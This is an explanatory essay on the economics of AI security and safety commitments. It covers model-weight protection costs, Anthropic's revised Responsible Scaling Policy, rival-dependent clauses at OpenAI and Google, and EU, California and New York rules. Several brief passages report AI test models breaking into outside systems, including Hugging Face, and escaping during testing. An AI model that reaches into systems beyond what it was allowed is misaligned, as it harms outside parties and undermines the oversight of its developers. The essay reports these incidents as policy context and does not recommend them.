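In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend on security. They studied two families of formulas for how the chance of a breach falls as spending rises. In both, the most profitable level of spending never exceeds about 37 per cent of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

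The result is easiest to derive for the family in which each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk. Let L be the expected loss without any spending, z the amount spent, and k a number that is higher when security works better. The firm wants to minimise

L × e^(−kz) + z

This total is lowest when z = ln(kL)/k, if kL is greater than 1. Dividing by L gives spending as a share of the expected loss, which is ln(kL)/(kL). The share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when kL equals e (about 2.72). The firm should spend a smaller share if security works less well than that, because it gets too little for its money, and also if security works better, because less spending is enough.

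A company with an expected loss of $1 billion can therefore justify spending at most about $370 million, even if the expected loss to society, including the company's own, is $20 billion. The table assumes that the company's best choice is to spend exactly this limit.

| Security spending | Risk that remains | Company's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1.00 billion | $20.0 billion |
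| $0.37 billion (best for the company) | 37% | $0.37 billion | $7.4 billion |
| $1.47 billion (best for society) | 1.8% | $0.02 billion | $0.4 billion |

Another $1.1 billion of security would prevent about $7 billion of expected harm, but the company would recover only about $350 million of it.

The actual shortfall may be larger, because both of Gordon and Loeb's families of functions assume that every dollar spent on security reduces the risk a little. But a shielded building gives almost no protection if a contractor can still log in from home. If security against a state were useless below $5 billion and complete above it, a company with $1 billion at stake would buy none, even though the spending would be worthwhile for society. The 37 per cent limit also fails when security works only above a threshold. If $900 million removed the whole risk, the same company should spend that much,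 which is 90 per cent of its expected loss.

### Investors, customers and the government as a buyer

If a company pays for all this security itself, its investors bear most of the cost at first, as with other fixed costs, whether or not rivals pay the same. Slower research, however, puts a company behind only if its rivals don't slow down too, and the company cannot bill anyone for the delay.

Ordinary customers have little reason to pay more for better-protected weights. A bank cares whether its own conversations leak, but it loses almost nothing if a foreign state copies the model. Such a theft would harm the American government, which also buys AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions agreements made in May with eight AI companies to use their systems on the Defense Department's classified networks.

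Defence contracts are a natural way for taxpayers to pay for protecting model weights. If every bidder has to meet the same security standard, each can include much of the cost in its price without losing the contract to a cheaper, less careful rival. The protection may also cover commercial models if the company keeps them in the same buildings. But the standard doesn't apply to a developer that doesn't want defence work or that the Pentagon has shut out. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, relying on contracts could leave out one of the companies most worth protecting.

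Thiergart suggests other incentives, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations, for companies that reach a certain security level. This would keep the cost out of the federal budget, but other electricity users might pay higher bills and neighbours might lose some of the protection that building regulations give them.

### A government-backed sprint

Nevo wants a two- to three-year national programme under the White House. Public agencies would fund research on chips and software and help companies screen their staff. Every quarter, government hackers would attack important AI systems using the methods of real spies, such as exploiting software flaws unknown to the public. Taxpayers would pay the hackers, and companies would presumably pay to fix the problems the hackers found.

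The buildings are the most expensive part. The Defense or Energy Department would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. Full-scale sites would follow, which the government would own and companies would help operate, much as contractors run America's national laboratories. Nevo thinks a data centre secure enough to resist a leading state is unlikely without government support.

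Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should subsidize security at companies as rich as Anthropic and OpenAI. If the government pays for security that a company would have bought anyway, the shareholders keep the saving. In the example above, the company would spend $370 million without help, so public money should go only towards the other $1.1 billion. But the government cannot easily tell how much a company would have spent without help, and a company that expects a subsidy has a reason to delay its own spending.

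Government ownership partly answers this objection, since the public keeps the buildings, but it also lets the government control who enters them and what runs there. In the dispute with Anthropic, the government retaliated through procurement rules, and the company could go to court. If the government had owned the data centre, it could have pressured the company more directly. Vetting could also exclude foreign researchers, on whom these companies depend heavily. Thiergart and Brundage both consider ordinary security clearances unworkable for the industry, Thiergart because they take too long and Brundage because so many important staff are not citizens.

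Nevo responds to the worry about slower research by saying that the programme would develop the tools without making companies use them yet. A shielded building wouldn't slow research until the research moved into it, but safety research could then suffer badly. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive programming next to the weights and require testing and a digital signature for all code that runs there, including the code for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. If a researcher who normally tries five versions of an experiment in a day needed a day to get each one approved, ten versions would take ten days instead of two.

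### Sharing the research

Brundage prefers to focus on protecting weights. He expects that protecting most of a company's research ideas would be too expensive, because an employee can pass on an idea in a sentence. Weights, by contrast, are large, and nearly all staff can do their work without direct access to them. He proposes that governments and philanthropists fund tools that every company could use, such as chips that keep data encrypted during computation and open-source software that lets employees query and adjust a model without being able to copy it.

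Suppose four companies each need such software and it costs $200 million to develop. They would spend $800 million in total if each developed its own, but $200 million, or $50 million each, if they shared the work. None would then gain an advantage by skipping it. Each would still prefer the other three to pay, which is the usual argument for publicly funding research. Brundage admits that companies would have to adapt shared tools to their own systems, so the saving would be smaller.

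Some sharing already happens through the SL5 Task Force, whose technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers. The standard thanks OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief for their contributions. Donors have also paid for part of the groundwork by funding RAND's 2024 report and helping to fund its 2026 study of secure data centres.

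This kind of research helps more with the $200 million tool than the $30 billion building. It could still make the building cheaper or reduce how much of it a company needs, and it avoids most objections to government ownership.

### What governments fund in late 2026

American taxpayers mainly fund guidance. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write advice on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which examines threats and security gaps and makes basic recommendations. A presidential memorandum in June also directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security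 agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

The same defence act could have a larger effect through contracts. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop physical and cybersecurity standards for AI and apply them to contractors (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The Pentagon must weigh the standards' benefits against how much they would slow AI development. Basumallik and colleagues suspect it will favour speed, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in his January AI strategy that "speed wins". None of the provisions they describe sets aside money for a developer's own security.

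Newer proposals in Congress focus on information and planning. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from October that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Senate bill S.4656 (govinfo) includes the theft of model weights among the incidents it covers. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June goes further and would pay to assess, but not to build, a central, highly secure, Pentagon-led project to develop advanced AI.

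British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, whose tests showed how quickly the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were advancing. The tests help companies and governments judge what they have to defend against, but the funding does not cover the defenses themselves.

### A cost that rivals took on together

In December 2026 competing companies accepted a security cost at the same time. On 2 December the National Security Agency called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption methods that should resist quantum computers. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but set no deadline.

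Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies would now finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later, and their most critical systems sooner.

Neither company has said what this will cost. Engineers have to find and replace every use of the old encryption and test the result, and some equipment may need replacing early. The rush probably takes engineers away from other projects. But once the new encryption works, research can continue much as before, which it can't on a sealed network.

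The companies also have strong selfish reasons to replace vulnerable encryption. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes the head of Cloudflare, who advised organisations to assume that anything using two of the most common encryption methods could be at risk. Those methods protect web traffic and online banking, so a developer that kept them would endanger its customers' data as well as its own weights. In the example of four firms, a company benefited from quietly dropping a common safeguard, but here a company that delayed would save some engineering work and might lose customers such as banks.

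NIST's public work also made the change easier. It had already published the new standards, so neither company had to invent its own encryption or get it accepted across the rest of the internet. This is close to what Brundage recommends, though better encryption does not stop a bribed employee who has access to the weights.

Customers may bear a smaller burden in the form of refused requests. Both companies are strengthening safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If these safeguards work like Fable's early classifiers, they will also block some requests from cryptographers who are looking for weaknesses in order to fix them.

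Outsiders can partly check this promise, unlike OpenAI's compute pledge, because anyone who connects to a company's public servers can see which encryption those servers offer. Outsiders will still be unable to see the internal systems that hold the weights.

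## Voluntary commitments rewritten because of rivals

Most voluntary safety promises began with one company binding itself and hoping others would follow, although Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their new encryption together. Anthropic published the first detailed frontier safety policy in September 2023. A typical policy names dangerous abilities in advance and sets out the protections the company will need once a model has them. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development.

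A voluntary safety commitment is easy to write but becomes expensive to keep when a model turns out to be dangerous and the protections aren't ready. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that what they do in that situation may depend on their rivals.

### What Anthropic promised in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards, grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), kept the risk acceptable. ASL-3 covered misuse by customers and theft by criminals, corporate spies and most insiders. A model needed it once it could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. Anthropic promised at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states, for a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one.

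The policy also said that if a model needed ASL-3 before Anthropic was ready, the company would first look for a stopgap, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model. If several stopgaps were safe enough, it would choose the one customers would notice least. If none worked, it would withdraw the model or, if the concern was theft, delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

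A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer reached one of the thresholds without equivalent protections and this posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review published by the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version. Many people still took the promise to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

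### What it dropped and what it kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Promise in 2025 | After February 2026 | Who would bear the cost first |
|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped, except in two situations that depend on rivals | Shareholders |
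| Security against theft by states | Recommendation for the whole industry, roughly at SL4 | Shareholders and research staff |
| Written case that a model able to replace a junior researcher is safe enough | Dropped for such models; the industry recommendation covers more capable ones | Safety staff |
| ASL-3 classifiers and security | Kept, whatever rivals do | Customers and shareholders |

Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead, though only for as long as the lead lasts. The other is when all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained catastrophic risk, in which case Anthropic will match them before going ahead. The company will also try to match a single rival's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

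Anthropic's main explanation is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up a promise that it expected to become expensive, at a time when it was not short of money.

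Williams and Freund report two further reasons, neither mainly about rivals. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to find its models harmless, because admitting that one had crossed a threshold could force a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argued that the highest levels of security, such as SL5, are not currently possible. A company that can't meet a standard even with unlimited money will eventually have to break or rewrite its promise to meet it.

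According to the reviewers, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals went without. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or fall well behind. Anthropic has since softened this slightly. In an April revision, which it called mostly a clarification, it said it might pause in other circumstances too. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it says it "would strongly consider" doing so, a commitment it could keep without ever pausing.

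### What the promises would have cost

A pause by one company imposes a potentially very large firm-specific cost. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10 per cent, delaying it by six months would forgo about $2.3 billion in sales at the rate of the second quarter of 2026. If 25 per cent of existing customers also left for better models, the company would lose a further $2.9 billion in sales each quarter. It could recover some of this by using the idle training chips to serve customers or run safety experiments. Shareholders would bear most of the loss, because a company whose models are falling behind would struggle to raise its prices.

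If every developer took part in the same pause, no company would lose customers to a better model. The main drawback would be a longer wait for everyone who wanted one. Investors would still lose from the delay, but pausing would no longer help a company's rivals overtake it.

Under Anthropic's recommendations, each developer would defend against the strongest attackers who are not themselves under a credible safety regime. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats. The cost of adequate security against states therefore falls as more of the likely attackers join. In the four-firm example, by contrast, a safeguard costs 2 per unit however many firms adopt it.

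The safeguards that Anthropic kept were much less expensive. By January 2026 its classifiers added about 1 per cent to the cost of running a large model. ASL-3 security costs more. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on it, which is 200 to 400 people in a company of 4,000. If each costs $500,000 a year, the total is $100 million to $200 million, or less than half a per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the second-quarter rate.

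So Anthropic kept the cheap measures and dropped the expensive ones, as the hypothesis predicts. Williams and Freund stress that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in operation. It also took on new work that rivals had not agreed to: a public list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The main cost of both is staff time.

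Low cost doesn't fully explain Anthropic's choice of commitments, because it left out two that Williams and Freund suggest and consider relatively cheap. One was a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for its safety goals, and the other was a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. A minimum budget would have been especially useful, because nothing in the company's ownership structure requires one. Anthropic's leaders may have avoided both promises because they had just found a fixed commitment so hard to live with.

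### How the clauses work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made room for its rivals ten months earlier, in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may reduce the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and three conditions apply:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
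- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. Its conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, which let Anthropic lower its requirements without remaining more protective than the careless rival. But they can still allow very weak safeguards. Suppose OpenAI and two other companies each stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests, and a fourth company releases an equally capable model that stops 50 per cent. OpenAI could drop to just above 50 per cent and still be more protective than the fourth company. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, since attackers could already use the fourth company's model. The clause also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards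 if the fourth company improves its own.

By relaxing a safeguard, OpenAI would mostly avoid losing business. A classifier takes little compute, but customers who tire of refusals can move to a rival's less protected model. OpenAI therefore has a stronger reason to relax a safeguard when a rival lacks it.

Google DeepMind puts more weight on benefits than on costs. The company called security a "collective-action problem" in a post about an earlier version of its policy (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says that certain measures lose much of their social value if other developers of equally capable models do not adopt them. This isn't a formal escape clause, but Google also considers rivals when judging whether a risk is acceptable. For misuse, it may consider whether other public models are similarly capable and poorly protected. It may also accept weaker security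 than it recommends if that matches the security others give similar models.

The argument about benefits is strongest for misuse and theft. A spy who can copy an equally good model from a careless company gains little by attacking a careful one. The argument is much weaker when the danger is the model's own behaviour. When OpenAI's test models broke into Hugging Face, better monitoring at Google would not have prevented it, but OpenAI's precautions are equally useful to Hugging Face however well Google monitors its own models. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists what other public models can do as a consideration for misuse, but not for models that could speed up AI research or escape control.

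If several companies have clauses like OpenAI's, one careless developer can lead all of them to lower their safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match a better safeguard can raise standards, but only when the safeguard is cheap enough. Companies can therefore drop an expensive safeguard under a clause like OpenAI's, and a promise like Anthropic's would not require them to restore it.

### Companies that went further than their rivals

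A few developments don't fit this pattern. In April 2026, two months after Anthropic's revision, Google raised the security it recommends for dangerous misuse capabilities. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, explains that the new standard keeps the old SL2 baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, including background checks, insider-threat teams and round-the-clock incident response. These are mostly fixed costs, so Alphabet's shareholders will pay. But Google was probably catching up, since Anthropic's ASL-3 standard already covered many of the same attackers, and Google can spread some of the cost over its other businesses.

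Anthropic's unconditional promise to keep its ASL-3 protections is a slightly better counterexample, since the company gave up its right to weaken them if a rival doesn't have them. But other companies also commit to protections of this kind. All twelve policies in METR's comparison included safeguards on the use of models, and eleven included protection for model weights.

Companies' written commitments also commonly included conditions for halting, but Anthropic judged that it could not rely on others to stop. Even when nearly every company has made the same promise, the burden of halting falls on the whole industry only if they all keep it.

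The most convincing counterexamples are companies' actions rather than their policies. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing the whole federal government as a customer, and OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026. Neither waited for a rival to go first. But OpenAI's pause lasted only two weeks and followed an accident at the company.

### Does acting alone hand over the lead?

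On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promise to pause. The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI development to go faster. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

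Anthropic's answer, given in its policy, is that a careful company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful ones. The example of four competing firms can test part of this claim. Suppose three firms have no safeguards, and the danger to the public is proportional to the number of units sold without safeguards. The fourth firm can sell without a safeguard, adopt the one that costs 2 per unit, or stop selling.

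| Choice of the fourth firm | Units it sells | Units its rivals sell | Unprotected units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 16.0 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| Safeguard | 14.4 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Stops selling | 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

If the firm adopts the safeguard, 14.4 units become safer and its rivals gain only 1.2 units. Anthropic's answer is therefore a weak reason to drop an ordinary safeguard, and the company doesn't use it as one, since it kept ASL-3.

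The argument about rivals is stronger when a firm pauses sales altogether. When the fourth firm stops selling, the other three expand from 16 units each to 20, which replaces three quarters of its sales. Their profits rise by 56 per cent, from 256 to 400 each. The fourth firm gives up its whole business, and the number of unprotected units falls only from 64 to 60, or about 6 per cent.

That is still a reduction, so the example doesn't support the stronger claim that a lone pause makes the world less safe. That claim holds only if the careful firm does some good by staying. Its product might be less dangerous than its rivals' even without adequate safeguards. If each of its units does less than three quarters as much harm as one of theirs, total harm is lower when it keeps selling. Or its research and the example it sets might make every company's product safer, in which case an improvement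 of just over 6 per cent across the industry would be enough.

Both conditions are plausible for Anthropic, but it is not a neutral judge of them. Any developer that considers itself more careful than average can reason the same way. If all four do, none of them will stop, even if each would have preferred that they all stop.

The example also ties danger to sales, but the worst risks may come from a single very capable model that its developer hasn't released. For those risks, timing matters more than market share. If the leader is three months ahead and pauses, the frontier stops advancing for at most three months, until a rival catches up. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead would give the world just that much time, and the company would lose its lead but not its place in the market.

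Williams and Freund add a benefit that neither calculation includes. A company that stopped selling or training would give credible evidence that it thought the danger was serious, which could persuade governments to act. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they ended up preferring an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, as Anthropic says, then by its own reasoning the company should campaign harder than it does for rules that bind everyone.

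### Promises made together

Joint promises should be easier to keep, because the companies that sign them share the burden. Several appeared in the autumn of 2026, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies made commitments on 29 September. The accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety, so a research team that lost an argument over chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did, could not use it to claim a specific share.

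The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

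The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. In the four-firm example, a firm that does not join a shared safeguard profits at the others' expense. Testing and incident alerts cost far less than that safeguard, so the signatories lose very little to companies that did not sign, and may well keep their promises as a result. But a company that already tests its models may have to change almost nothing.

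On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

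If every leading developer accepted such a limit, they would all share the cost of a pause, but not equally. The company in front would have to wait at the limit while the others caught up, so its shareholders would lose an advantage they had paid for. A developer outside the agreement could keep going and win customers from everyone inside it.

The proposal also needs a way to measure ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten every time has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the probability rises to one in five. Under a limit, no company could go below a set perplexity unless it showed that its safeguards were good enough.

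Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A company could then hold its model's perplexity at the agreed level while making the model better at writing software or breaking into computers.

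A company can gain by quietly dropping a safeguard that its rivals keep. If the metric is easy to game, the company wouldn't have to hide anything. It could publish an accurate perplexity figure every month and still gain an advantage over them.

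## Legal requirements in the European Union, California and New York

Voluntary agreements set no penalty for a company that quietly drops a safeguard. The European Union and California can now fine such a company in some cases, and New York will be able to from January 2027. But their laws mostly require a developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, and the developer decides much of what goes into it.

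| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which a model falls under the frontier rules | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Yearly revenue above which the full duties apply | No minimum | $500 million | $500 million |
| In force | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
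| Fee for supervision | No | No | Yes |

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months. The EU's threshold is a tenth as many operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models it considers risky enough.

### Europe's duties and its Code of Practice

Every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission. If the model poses "systemic risk", which roughly means it is among the most capable, the company must also test it for dangers, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from attack.

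Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or they can meet the same duties in another way. Signatories to the code's Safety and Security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, write a safety framework, decide which risks they consider acceptable and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model.

The Code also comes close to requiring a safety budget. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under Measure 8.2, a company must give the people who manage systemic risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Such a rule might have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team. But the measure sets no amount, and the people it covers, those who oversee, own, monitor or check risks, may not include a long-term research team.

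The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for the first year. It can now demand documents, inspect models and order changes. According to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine a company just for refusing to provide information. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this matters little at the frontier, where customers move to new models within months.

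A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems. It asked how many incidents had happened, how they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices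 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The Commission may have trouble going further. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and a model under test may not be on any market yet.

### What California and New York require

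The California and New York laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports, which makes it easier to comply with both, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer's framework must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what protections it then applies, how it secures unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

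With each new model, the developer also publishes a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as this report, so companies that already publish one have little extra to write. Developers with revenue below the threshold publish a much shorter report without the risk assessments, but they must still report serious incidents.

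The New York legislature originally passed a tougher bill, which banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 cut the fines by 90 per cent and removed the ban, so developers must publish a safety plan but do not have to meet a required level of protection.

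Even the reporting rules have a large gap in their coverage of security. New York's RAISE Act requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But New York counts the theft of model weights as reportable only if it results in death, injury or a catastrophe. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to tell the state.

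### What a plan costs and what protection costs

The cost of compliance can't be worked out from the RAISE Act's text or from a fine of $1 million, but a hypothetical example gives a sense of scale. If a developer employed 40 people at $500,000 a year each to write the framework, prepare reports and answer regulators, it would spend $20 million a year. The table compares this with the rough cost of Anthropic's ASL-3 security. Anthropic's annual revenue is its second-quarter 2026 revenue multiplied by four.

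| Requirement | Yearly cost | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of revenue at the $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a plan | $20 million | 0.04% | 4% |
| Provide ASL-3 security | $100–200 million | 0.2–0.4% | 20–40% |

The last column overstates the burden on small companies, because they have fewer buildings and employees to protect. Anthropic expected security to take 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. At a company of 500 people, that share would cost $12.5 million to $25 million, or 2.5 to 5 per cent of revenue. Paperwork falls less with company size, because a company with one model has to describe its methods in about as much detail as a company with five.

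A required level of protection costs a company much more if reaching it delays a release. If each week of delay costs Anthropic about $89 million in sales, a ten-week delay costs more than 40 times as much as the paperwork.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a requirement might work. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to present a structured argument, with evidence, that it is safe enough. The regulator would assume that the system was unsafe unless the argument was convincing. In one of the paper's examples, the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million. A company that followed its own framework perfectly could still fail, because it would also have to show that the framework was good enough.

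Buhl and colleagues also warned that nobody knew how to make such an argument reliably for more dangerous future systems. A strict version of the rule could therefore effectively ban those systems until researchers find a method. Some people would welcome that, but it would cost developers far more than any reporting requirement.

Under the EU's rules, developers choose their own methods and risk limits, but the European Commission can order them to do more. How much the law costs developers will depend mainly on how often the Commission does so.

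### When every company has to pay

A legal requirement makes the whole industry bear a cost that only one company bore before. In the four-firm example, this raises the share of a per-unit cost that is passed on in prices from 20 to 80 per cent. The firm that already had the safeguard sees its profit rise by 17 per cent, from 207 to 243, when its three rivals have to adopt it, while each rival's profit falls by about 10 per cent. Customers pay most of the added cost, as the price rises from 36.4 to 37.6.

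A careful developer therefore has a commercial reason to support regulation, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A company that worries about AI would want the law anyway, so the commercial reason doesn't show that Anthropic's support was cynical.

Plans and reports are mostly fixed costs, so requiring them would raise prices much less than requiring classifiers would. But the California and New York laws require classifiers only if the company's own framework does.

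The law must also stop companies from cheating. When all four firms use a safeguard that costs 2 per unit, a firm that drops it gains 52 a year. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, which is less than 18 on the firm's yearly sales of 587. The firm would therefore profit from dropping the safeguard even if regulators were certain to catch it.

The same fine is large enough to deter a firm from dropping a cheaper safeguard. If the safeguard costs 0.2 per unit, dropping it gains the firm only about 5 a year, while a fine of 3 per cent comes to about 17. A 30 per cent chance of being fined each year would therefore make dropping it unprofitable. Fines of this size mainly protect the safeguards that companies find easiest to keep anyway.

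Europe's maximum fines are still far larger than America's. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that Alphabet's would exceed €9 billion. Anthropic's would be about $138 million based on its 2025 revenue and more than $1 billion based on its 2026 revenue. In New York, a first violation would cost Anthropic at most $1 million, which it earned about every 11 minutes in the second quarter. The state would have to prove dozens of violations for the fines to equal one day's revenue.

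Losing access to European customers could cost a firm more than the fine. If the firm in the example made a fifth of its profit in Europe, a year's exclusion would cost it about 49, nearly as much as it gained by dropping the expensive safeguard. The Commission may hesitate to use its power to exclude a firm, because doing so would also harm European businesses that rely on the firm's model.

### Paying for the regulator

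New York makes large developers pay for their own supervision. The state's Department of Financial Services will divide the full cost of administering the law among them in "pro rata shares", and a developer that does not pay may not operate its models in the state. The law does not specify the total cost or how the shares will be calculated.

If the new office cost $20 million a year and eight companies qualified, equal shares would be $2.5 million each. That is 0.5 per cent of revenue for a company at the threshold and a far smaller percentage for Anthropic. If shares were based on revenue, the largest developers would pay most of the bill. Either way, New York taxpayers would not bear the expense, and a state budget cut would be less likely to leave the law without inspectors.

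The AI Act has no such fee, so European taxpayers fund the AI Office. The EU already charges large online platforms for supervision under another law, at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*. OpenAI would pay nothing under a similar fee while it makes losses, even though some of the Commission's most urgent work has come from OpenAI's models.

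### Companies and models outside the law

Thresholds spare small companies but measure danger imperfectly. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train a very capable model and avoid the full American duties because it has no revenue. OpenAI, by contrast, had enough chips by the end of 2025 to reach New York's compute threshold in about two days, if Epoch AI's estimate is right.

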